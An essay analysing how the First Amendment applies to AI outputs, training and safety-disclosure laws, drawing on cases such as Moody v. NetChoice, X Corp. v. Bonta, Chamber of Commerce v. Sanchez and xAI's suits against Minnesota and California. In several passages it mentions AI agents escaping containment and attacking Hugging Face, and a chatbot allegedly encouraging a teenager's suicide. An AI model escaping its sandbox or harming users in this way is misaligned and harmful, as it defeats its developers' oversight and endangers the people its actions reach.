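The Supreme Court came closest to this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards, much as a newspaper does. But the Court set aside both appeals court rulings because neither court had examined everything the laws covered. A company that challenges a law as a whole must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones.

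The majority expressly declined to address feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online, without applying the platform's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further in a separate opinion. She imagined a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which ones qualify, and she asked whether a human would then have made an expressive choice. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, also questioned whether decisions that even an algorithm's programmers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones, but neither opinion answered the question.

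A chatbot has features of both kinds of system. When a developer writes principles for its model's answers about elections and trains the model to follow them, the developer is applying its own standards, an activity the majority protected. Most answers are closer to Barrett's example, because the model determines their content. A court could sensibly protect the principles without treating every sentence the model produces as the company's speech.

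### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words and the users' right to receive them.

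In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. In her view, the company had compared chatbots to video games and films without explaining why words that a language model strings together are speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

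Conway left open whether AI output is speech, though her ruling is often cited as holding that it is not. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so Conway never had to decide the question. Even if she had, a trial judge's ruling would not have bound other courts.

### Montana's law on election deepfakes

In September 2026 a federal judge blocked Montana from enforcing a deepfake law, SB 25, against one political committee. The law bars AI-made deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. Before the June primary, the committee, whose treasurer is the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sent mailers with pictures altered to show candidates holding Pride flags or wearing similar buttons. Candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, but the complaints have since been dismissed, according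 to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*.

Judge Susan Watters found that Bartel and the committee were likely to win. According to the Idaho State Journal, she reasoned that the law treated equally deceptive images differently depending on whether they attacked a candidate or promoted one. A fake picture of a candidate rescuing a child could be legal while a fake picture of him taking a bribe was not. She considered this likely viewpoint discrimination, which is presumptively unconstitutional. She also relied partly on the law's exceptions for satire and parody.

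The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana can still enforce SB 25 against everyone else. Watters followed *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy for people who are not part of the lawsuit. The injunction is preliminary, and a final judgment could differ.

Watters did not need to decide whether AI output is speech, because people had chosen the pictures and posted them to voters. It is hard to deny that a person who adopts an output in this way is speaking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* poses a harder case. A man gives an AI system the goal of defeating every politician who wants to regulate AI, and the system picks the targets, writes the attacks and publishes them across social media. He has a political aim but contributes almost nothing to the content of the messages.

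### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits companies that supply AI tools from letting users "nudify" images, but it does not apply to people who share the results. To nudify is to alter or generate an image so that it realistically shows an identifiable person's intimate body part that was not shown in the original. Legislators passed the bill by a combined vote of 197 to 1, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026. Victims can sue for damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows such use. A company whose filter failed 1,000 times could therefore be liable for up to $500 million.

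The state had strong evidence of harm. Three women told a legislative committee that a man they knew had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days after a new editing feature launched, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

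xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images without consent. Its complaint is that the law also reaches lawful expression, including some consensual images, and punishes a company for what its users make despite its safeguards.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Attorney General's Office replies that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. It points out that the company's complaint describes the outputs as images and videos "that users create". In Colorado, xAI had instead called developing Grok an expressive act. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a company can express views through a chatbot and merely supply an image tool. But a developer has an interest in calling outputs its own when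 it wants constitutional protection and the user's when it could be held liable for harm.

The state also argues that xAI cannot speak for its users, because the company's rules forbid nudification and it has sued users who evaded its controls. This argument is somewhat persuasive for users who want to make fake nudes, but less so for an artist whose subject has consented and who shares the company's interest in a narrower law.

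The level of review depends on whether the law targets content. Minnesota says HF 1606 regulates a tool's function, and cites the gun-printing ruling. But an official has to look at what a picture shows to know whether a tool broke the law, so a court could well call the ban content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The state could still win, as it did in 2020, when the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a criminal law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Masnick (2026) points out in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* that the older law survived strict scrutiny because it required intent and lack of consent and had seven exemptions, including ones for journalists and medical treatment. He considers HF 1606 far too broad by comparison.

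Intent matters most for other AI laws. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes HF 1606 as a strict-liability law, meaning a company can be liable without knowing about the image. The Supreme Court rejected strict liability for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959), because a seller who risked jail for any obscene book on his shelves would stock only the books he had inspected. An AI company might similarly block many lawful requests. There is some evidence of this in Minnesota. xAI reported that its moderation of image-editing prompts rose by more than 10% after it changed Grok, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The figure does not show how many of the extra blocked prompts were lawful, and it comes from a company that wants to overturn the law.

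None of the rulings so far settles these arguments. Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the public interest strongly favoured the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits.

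xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold during the appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The judges may have thought that xAI had a good First Amendment case, or may only have disagreed with Frank about the delay. The same court had upheld the denial of an injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law in February, so it does not block AI laws automatically. The appeal was still pending when Kosseff wrote in November.

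### California's rules on what chatbots tell children

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, regulates conversation more directly than any of the laws above. From July 2027, companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots from encouraging minors to kill themselves or use drugs. The law also covers chatbots that claim to be human, urge a child to hide the conversations, or use "excessive praise or flattery". By default, a minor's chatbot must not remember past conversations and must stop after one hour at a time or two hours in a day.

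The law's name appears to refer to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. When Governor Newsom signed an earlier law on companion chatbots that October, he said that technology without real guardrails could exploit, mislead and endanger children. The rules on secrecy, flattery and session length are meant to keep a child from becoming dependent on a chatbot and from hiding a crisis from people who could help.

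FIRE, the free-speech group that intervened in the *Garcia* debate, objects that the state is policing protected conversation. It argues that nobody can say exactly when praise becomes excessive, so companies will suppress more than the law requires. FIRE relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court held that California's power to protect children did not include a general power to choose which ideas reach them. FIRE also argues that time limits and memory settings restrict expression even though they look like product design. Companies that do not rely on age signals would have to apply the child settings to everyone, so adults would lose access too.

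The vagueness objection is strong against the flattery rule but much weaker against the rule on claiming to be human, because a company can easily test whether its model makes that claim. The age objection has been less certain since *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that made pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. But the Texas law restricted material that minors have no right to see, while teenagers may lawfully read most of what a chatbot tells them.

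Even the suicide provision could face a serious challenge if courts treat outputs exactly like human speech. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide. The victims in that case were adults, and a state has more power to protect children.

### What each answer would mean for rules on catastrophic risk

Salib argues that effective AI safety rules must, for technical reasons, include limits on what AI systems can "say". He told VentureBeat, in the article *Are AI outputs protected speech?*, that treating outputs as protected speech would be "quite dire for our ability to regulate these systems".

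**If the First Amendment fully protects outputs,** a rule requiring models to refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus would probably face strict scrutiny, because it would restrict speech based on its content. The state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. It might struggle to justify requiring developers to train a closed model to refuse if a filter on the public product worked equally well. The case for requiring such training would be stronger for open-weight models, because users can remove the filter. The state could still punish speech in the traditional unprotected categories. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists incitement, true threats and obscenity among them. Whether dangerous technical information also belongs there is a separate dispute.

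Fully protecting model output as speech would also leave much of safety regulation intact. An agent breaks into a computer by generating text, but that text consists of commands to a machine, which are unprotected under *Corley*. A rule that required OpenAI to contain agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would not restrict what its chatbot may tell a customer. The best evidence of danger so far concerns hacking, so the free-speech objection applies least to much of the regulation with the strongest factual support.

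If the First Amendment protects outputs only for listeners, the state could regulate models much more freely before release than after. It could require tests, containment and security for internal models without withholding anything from the public. A law requiring developers to train public models to refuse whole subjects would be easier to challenge. A biologist could object that she can no longer get lawful help with vaccine research, and the state would need to show that it had kept the forbidden subject narrow. A developer might also have to show that it can represent its customers, as Character Technologies did. Minnesota says xAI can't meet this requirement.

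If the First Amendment does not protect outputs, a state would normally need only a rational reason to require refusals, even overbroad ones that blocked harmless chemistry homework. People who publish AI-made work would keep their rights, as Bartel did with his mailers. But a reader who only asked a chatbot a question would have no constitutional objection if the state had dictated the answer. Salib does not go this far, because he would give listeners and users some protection.

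## Whether developers can be made to disclose safety information

A law that requires a safety report compels speech, because the developer's staff must write the report in ordinary sentences for other people to read. A developer can therefore object to the law without proving that training or a model's outputs are speech. The First Amendment applies even if the report contains only facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of their recent collections had gone to charity.

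SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 work mainly by requiring disclosure and reporting, so the free-speech claim most likely to affect them is that they compel speech. But courts let governments require many disclosures, including ingredient lists and company accounts. Whether the AI laws survive a challenge depends largely on which kind of disclosure a judge thinks a safety report resembles.

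### Facts about a product and opinions about the world

In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court set the usual test for laws on commercial speech, which in the clearest cases means speech that proposes a sale. New York had barred an electric utility from running ads that encouraged people to use more electricity. The Court struck down the ban under a form of intermediate scrutiny that also requires a law to advance the state's interest directly.

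The more lenient *Zauderer* test comes from the case of an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own service. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* explains that requiring a business to add information restricts speech less than silencing the business does.

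The Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The majority refused to apply the lenient test because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinic's, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". A separate notice, for unlicensed centres, failed even under *Zauderer*. California had shown only a hypothetical need for it, and a billboard reading "Choose Life" might have had to carry 29 more words from the government in up to 13 languages. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

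A judge who follows these cases will usually go through three steps:

1. Decide whether the required statement is commercial speech. If it is not, strict scrutiny normally applies.
2. If it is, decide whether it contains only factual, uncontroversial information about the company's own product or service. If so, *Zauderer* review applies.
3. If the statement is commercial but fails that description, apply *Central Hudson*.

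Judges disagree about whether a statement is controversial because of its subject, the public's reaction or its exact words. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered cancer warnings that California wanted on the weedkiller glyphosate. One international agency had classed it as a probable carcinogen, but most regulators disagreed. The court held that none of the proposed warnings survived intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have publicised its view itself. California had drafted those warnings, but AI disclosure laws mostly let companies write their own text. That removes one objection but leaves open whether a state can make a company take a position at all.

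### Two courts on the same law

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state how the terms defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference. It also had to include statistics on the posts the company had flagged in each category, according to *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, sued. The trial judge treated the reports as permissible commercial disclosures under *Zauderer*, according to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

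In September 2024, a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It held that the category reports were probably not commercial speech, because a company that says whether it defines "hate speech" also reveals whether it thinks the category should exist and whether users should be free to post such material. The panel therefore applied strict scrutiny and found the law too broad, since California could have required platforms to disclose only whether they moderated certain categories, without making them define those categories.

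New York enacted a nearly identical law in 2024, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp. sued again, and on 26 August 2026 Judge John Cronan dismissed the case, *X Corp. v. James*, in a ruling that Mondaq summarises. Cronan reasoned that the law requires a company to disclose only whether its current terms define certain categories and what the definitions are, not its reasons or opinions. The policies may be controversial, he wrote, but "the fact that they are what they are is not". He compared them to a restaurant's menu, where the restaurant chooses the dishes but the number of calories in each is still a fact.

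Cronan's reading fits the text of the law better. Anyone can check whether X's terms define hate speech, and the company can truthfully answer no. The Ninth Circuit's concern is more convincing as a matter of politics, because the legislature picked five subjects on which platforms face constant pressure and made the platforms account to an elected prosecutor. Cronan's ruling does not bind other judges, and an appeal is likely. For now, federal judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, while those in New York have no equivalent precedent against a state disclosure law. The RAISE Act could therefore survive a challenge that defeats the matching part of SB 53.

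### Emissions data and climate-risk reports

The Ninth Circuit returned to compelled disclosure on 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws of 2023. SB 253, written by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court's estimate was that roughly 1,971 companies fall under the emissions law and 2,675 under the climate-risk law.

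SB 253 divides a company's emissions into three scopes by source. Scope 1 covers emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 covers emissions from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its chain of suppliers and customers, such as those from the farms that supply a food company.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a two-judge majority, treated Scope 1 and Scope 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to prospective investors. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available,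 and let this part of the law stand. California persuaded the court partly with studies in which mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

The requirement to disclose Scope 3 figures failed because the figures describe what other people do. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the majority thought the figures were too weakly connected to the company's own business to count as commercial speech. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less burdensome options, such as publishing its own estimates.

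SB 261 failed for another reason. It requires companies to report "material risk of harm to immediate and long-term financial outcomes", as the Central District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) quotes the statute. To do so, a company has to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the Ninth Circuit distinguished reporting past emissions from making predictive and normative judgments. The majority considered those judgments subjective opinions on a politically contested subject. It held that California could have offered incentives for voluntary reports or, to reduce emissions, regulated them directly.

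Judge Mark Bennett, who had also joined *X Corp. v. Bonta*, would have blocked SB 253 as well. He argued that a company's emissions report doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to the National Law Review. His objection has some force, because investors can find nearly anything useful, including a chief executive's politics, and a state could demand almost any statement if usefulness were enough. The majority answers that the information must also be factual and about the company's own operations.

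The ruling decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues. A trial judge now has to determine whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without Scope 3. The statute has a severability clause, which helps the state. Either side had until 23 November to petition for a rehearing by a larger panel.

### California's training-data law

A third California dispute concerns AI training itself. AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. It covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and developers must post a new summary when they substantially change a system, for example by fine-tuning it. The law has no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies.

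Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics that a summary must cover:

- where the datasets came from or who owns them, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how they serve the system's purpose, what types of data they contain and roughly how many data points;
- whether they include copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
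- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed them;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data.

AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, which Attorney General Rob Bonta later used against OpenAI.

#### xAI's objections

xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It makes three kinds of claim. The first is compelled speech. xAI says that forcing it to describe how it builds Grok is no different constitutionally from forbidding it to speak, and that strict scrutiny applies because the law targets particular content and viewpoints.

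xAI has two pieces of evidence for the charge of viewpoint discrimination. The National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026) reports that the legislature said the law would help to identify and mitigate bias. The law also exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes xAI's argument that, by exempting them, the state has judged secrecy to matter more for a military model than for one that helps with creative writing. The argument about bias is stronger, since people disagree about what counts as bias in a chatbot. The exemptions sort systems by what they do, and it is hard to see how that favours a viewpoint.

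xAI's other claims are that the law is too vague to follow and that it takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. xAI says competitors could learn from the summaries which data to collect. The takings claim deserves more attention than it usually gets. S.T.O.P., a privacy group that supports California, compares AB 2013 to an ingredient label, but in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The state could then publish them, and the court found that this would take the companies' trade secrets. The comparison helps California only if the summaries are general enough not to reveal trade secrets.

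#### Judge Bernal's ruling

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He found that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because training data are something that buyers "are entitled to consider when choosing their model" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He saw no sign of a plan to regulate or censor models based on their data. xAI had asserted that consumers care more about how a product performs than about what went into it. That may be true of most customers, but a hospital has a practical reason to ask whether a model was trained on data from patients like its own.

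Bernal considered *Central Hudson* a better fit than *Zauderer*, so he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the most lenient test. California still won at this stage. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally to prove its case.

Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which requires more than a possibility of success, but wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

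#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and several groups filed briefs for California in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* outlines its own brief, which argues that courts should review laws leniently when they help accurate information about commercial products reach the public. The Knight Institute exists to defend free speech, so its support for a compelled disclosure is notable. It has in mind the rights of users, who cannot judge a system whose makers control all the information about it.

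MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a second research group and several AI researchers warn that undisclosed data can hide illegal material or "benchmark contamination", meaning that a model has already seen the questions in a test. If a model has trained on the answers to a safety test, a good score may be very weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

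Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that later sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed another brief with almost 30 co-signatories. Its lawyer, Ben Rashkovich, expected the courts to side with California but feared a broad ruling. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports concern that if xAI won under strict scrutiny, the disclosure requirements in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 could be at risk. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue, and a temporary injunction can keep information from the public for a year or more.

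The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited the court's recent rulings on drug-price and climate disclosure. Judge Danielle Forrest also pressed California's lawyer on where the power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force.

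*Sanchez*, then nine days old, may answer Forrest's question. The power to compel disclosure would end where a company has to report on strangers or predict the future. AB 2013 mostly stays within that limit. It requires xAI to disclose when it collected its data and whether it paid for them, which are facts about its own past conduct. The question about protected material is harder, because a company may have to make a legal judgment about millions of works, and its answer could help someone who is suing it for copyright infringement.

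The summaries published so far also suggest the burden is light. OpenAI lists broad categories of sources, including public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary is similarly general. Summaries this general make it harder for xAI to show that compliance destroys its secrets, though California could still decide they are inadequate and demand more.

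### Applying the rulings to SB 53

None of these rulings concerned AI safety, so we can only infer their consequences for SB 53. But *Sanchez* is a fairly close comparison. Like the climate laws, SB 53 requires large companies to report some facts and assess some risks, and its heaviest duties start at the same revenue threshold as SB 261's.

A single release report can contain both kinds of statement. Suppose a large developer writes the following about a new model:

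- "We released the model on 4 May. It accepts text and images, and we intend it for office work."
- "It completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 31 of 200 attempts."
- "In our judgment, it does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack."

A court would probably see the first statement as a product label. The second resembles Scope 1 data, because it reports what the company measured on its own product, and a reader with access to the same model and equipment could repeat the test. The third is much closer to SB 261, because it depends on what attackers will try, how well other people defend their networks, and how large an increase in risk counts as material.

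The table sorts SB 53's duties in this way. The last column is a judgment about how vulnerable each duty would be to a First Amendment challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

| Duty in SB 53 | Closest comparison | Who receives it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release report: date, languages, intended uses | Product label | The public | Low |
| Release report: summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, from large developers | Test results resemble emissions data; conclusions resemble a climate-risk report | The public | Low for results, high for conclusions |
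| Safety framework, from large developers | Partly *X Corp.*'s policy reports, partly a climate-risk report | The public | Moderate to high |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, from large developers | Climate-risk report | A state agency, in confidence | Moderate |
| Incident reports | Emissions data | A state agency, in confidence | Low |

Of the disclosures a law could require, incident reports are the safest from a free-speech challenge. The developer gives the date, a short description of what happened and the reason it counts as an incident. Deciding what counts takes some judgment, but employers have long had to decide which workplace injuries are serious enough to report.

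The safety framework is the hardest disclosure to classify as fact or opinion. Some of it describes existing practice, such as how the company protects unreleased weights and which managers are responsible. If a company already has such policies, their contents would be facts under Cronan's reasoning in *X Corp. v. James*. But SB 53 also makes the company say how it decides that a model's abilities pose a catastrophic risk and whether its precautions are adequate. A company that thinks such risks are unrealistic still has to write about them. Under *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it could argue that defining a threshold for catastrophe expresses a view, just as defining hate speech does.

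California can reasonably reply that SB 261 made companies write about how climate change might affect them, whereas SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product. Drug and aircraft makers routinely disclose such dangers, and *NIFLA* left established safety warnings alone. SB 53 also lets a developer choose its own thresholds and say that it considers the danger remote, if that is its honest view. But being able to call the danger remote helps California's case only a little, because companies could also have written under SB 261 that climate change posed no serious risk to them.

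Whether a state can require disclosure also depends on the type of danger. An assessment of misuse has the same weakness as Scope 3 reporting, because whether a model helps a terrorist depends largely on the terrorist. An assessment of whether agents can escape a company's own test environment concerns the company's own operations, as Scope 1 reporting does. After the Hugging Face break-in, a state could present such an assessment as a record of measured events rather than a forecast.

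Classifying SB 53's disclosures as commercial speech is a further difficulty. Bernal relied on consumers choosing between models, and the majority in *Sanchez* relied on investors, but SB 53 exists mainly to protect people who may be neither consumers nor investors. California could respond that customers and investors also want to know whether a model is likely to attack someone's computers. Anthropic described catastrophic incidents in the filing for its share offering. This argument is easier to make for a released product than for a model the company uses only internally, although investors have an interest in both.

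### Reports that only the government sees

Courts have partly accepted the argument that confidential reports avoid the compelled-speech problem because the company says nothing to the public. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a fund manager objected to reporting its investments to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the reports would go to the commission and not to the public. Requirements to file tax returns and workplace injury reports would be hard to defend if every compelled statement to an agency needed strict scrutiny.

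A court can strike down a disclosure requirement even if the state promises to keep the information confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the filings online. That case concerned freedom of association, and an AI company's incident reports do not reveal anyone's political allies. But those reports could also leak, which is a particular concern when they describe how a model got past its controls.

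*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) is a bigger problem for SB 53. California had required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce the danger, and give the reports to the attorney general on request. The state would have kept them confidential. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harm to children and pushed them to censor what children could see.

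SB 53's summaries of risk from internal use resemble the reports in *NetChoice*, since in both cases a company assesses a danger, describes it and sends the result to the state. But in *NetChoice* California was worried about what children would read, so a company could reduce the risk only by suppressing speech. A developer reduces the risk from internal use by isolating a model or restricting which computers it can reach, which doesn't limit anyone's access to ideas. A judge who considered that difference decisive could uphold the summaries even though they contain predictions, but one who read *NetChoice* as protecting companies from having to give opinions at all would probably strike them down.

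### What California would have to prove

If a court applied intermediate scrutiny to SB 53, the state would need evidence that disclosure directly advances safety. In *Sanchez* it had the studies on emissions, but nobody has comparable figures for AI accidents, and SB 53 had been in force for six months and did not prevent the July break-in. California would do better to defend the law as a way to inform the public and the legislature, because an accurate report informs them whether or not it changes a company's behaviour.

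The state would find strict scrutiny much harder to satisfy, because the court in *Sanchez* counted voluntary reporting as a less restrictive alternative, and most leading developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The state could answer that OpenAI did not tell the public about escapes it found in May, and that several companies have weakened their voluntary promises. It would then have to explain why it needs a company's opinions as well as the facts.

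A legislature can lower the legal risk by requiring developers to disclose the results of specified tests instead of an overall verdict on safety, and incident logs instead of forecasts. Trade secrets are less of a problem for SB 53 than for AB 2013, because SB 53 lets developers redact them from what they publish. Putting the same duties into a federal statute such as the FRONTIER Act would not remove the free-speech objection.

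Like the direct limits on emissions that the majority in *Sanchez* suggested, a duty to isolate an AI model during tests compels no speech. If companies that want less regulation successfully challenge safety-report requirements, they could encourage legislatures to regulate training itself instead, which would cost developers considerably more than reporting.

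## Whether the state may restrict training to prevent catastrophe

Even if a court decides that the First Amendment covers training, a safety law may still be valid. Governments can restrict protected activity when they have a strong enough reason and the law is tailored closely enough to that reason. The strictness of both requirements depends largely on whether the law targets a model's actions or the information it provides, and a rule about mass-casualty weapons can target both.

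### Laws aimed at conduct

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. Federal law made it a crime to destroy the card, and he argued that burning it was speech. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld his conviction anyway. Under its test, a law that restricts conduct with an expressive side is valid if:

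- the government has the power to pass such a law;
- the law furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- the law restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card. The government needed the cards to run the draft, and burning one would have caused the same problem if he had done it to light a cigarette. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court ruled for a protester whom Texas had prosecuted for burning an American flag. Texas wanted to preserve the flag as a symbol of national unity. The Court refused to apply the *O'Brien* test because burning a flag damages a symbol only through the message it sends.

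The *O'Brien* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, so despite the wording of its last requirement, a government does not have to choose the least restrictive rule that would work.

Many rules on training would pass this test easily. An agent that escapes from its sandbox and attacks a hospital's computers does the same damage whatever its developer wanted to express, so a rule requiring developers to isolate agents has nothing to do with ideas.

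Salib and colleagues, the three law professors who defended SB 1047 against the free-speech objection, think courts should review nearly all frontier safety rules this leniently. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A limit on distributing weights responds to what the weights can do. Courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even on source code, which people can read.
2. A limit on outputs affects tools for expression and people who want information, not a human speaker, so a deferential test applies. Often this is intermediate scrutiny.
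3. Preventing mass deaths is a substantial interest. The Supreme Court has accepted much lesser ones, such as preserving access to broadcast television.
4. SB 1047 dealt specifically with hazardous abilities, so it was well enough tailored.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 is less secure, because the Supreme Court did not defer to the government in *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, even though only the readers had rights. Premise 1 becomes doubtful when a model's dangerous act is explaining something to a person.

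### What *TikTok v. Garland* adds

The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) is the best recent guide to how the justices treat technology laws justified by national security. Congress had forbidden companies to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok and some of its users argued that this effectively banned a platform on which 170 million Americans expressed themselves. The Court doubted that a rule about who controls a company regulates expression directly, but it assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law.

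The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to the TikTok law for two reasons. The law applied to TikTok because a foreign adversary controlled it, and TikTok could not escape the law by changing the content of its videos. The government's main justification, stopping China from collecting Americans' personal data, was also unrelated to that content.

The Court then found it reasonable to infer that China might use its power over ByteDance to obtain this data, though nobody had shown that it had done so. The justices wrote that legislators often have to forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable". TikTok suggested milder measures, including disclosure requirements and limits on data sharing, but under intermediate scrutiny their existence did not make the law invalid.

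A government defending an AI safety law would rely heavily on both points, but the ruling is narrow. The Court stressed TikTok's scale and its exposure to a foreign adversary, and said that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own analysis. It also deferred to Congress on national security and foreign policy, where California or New York could not claim the same expertise.

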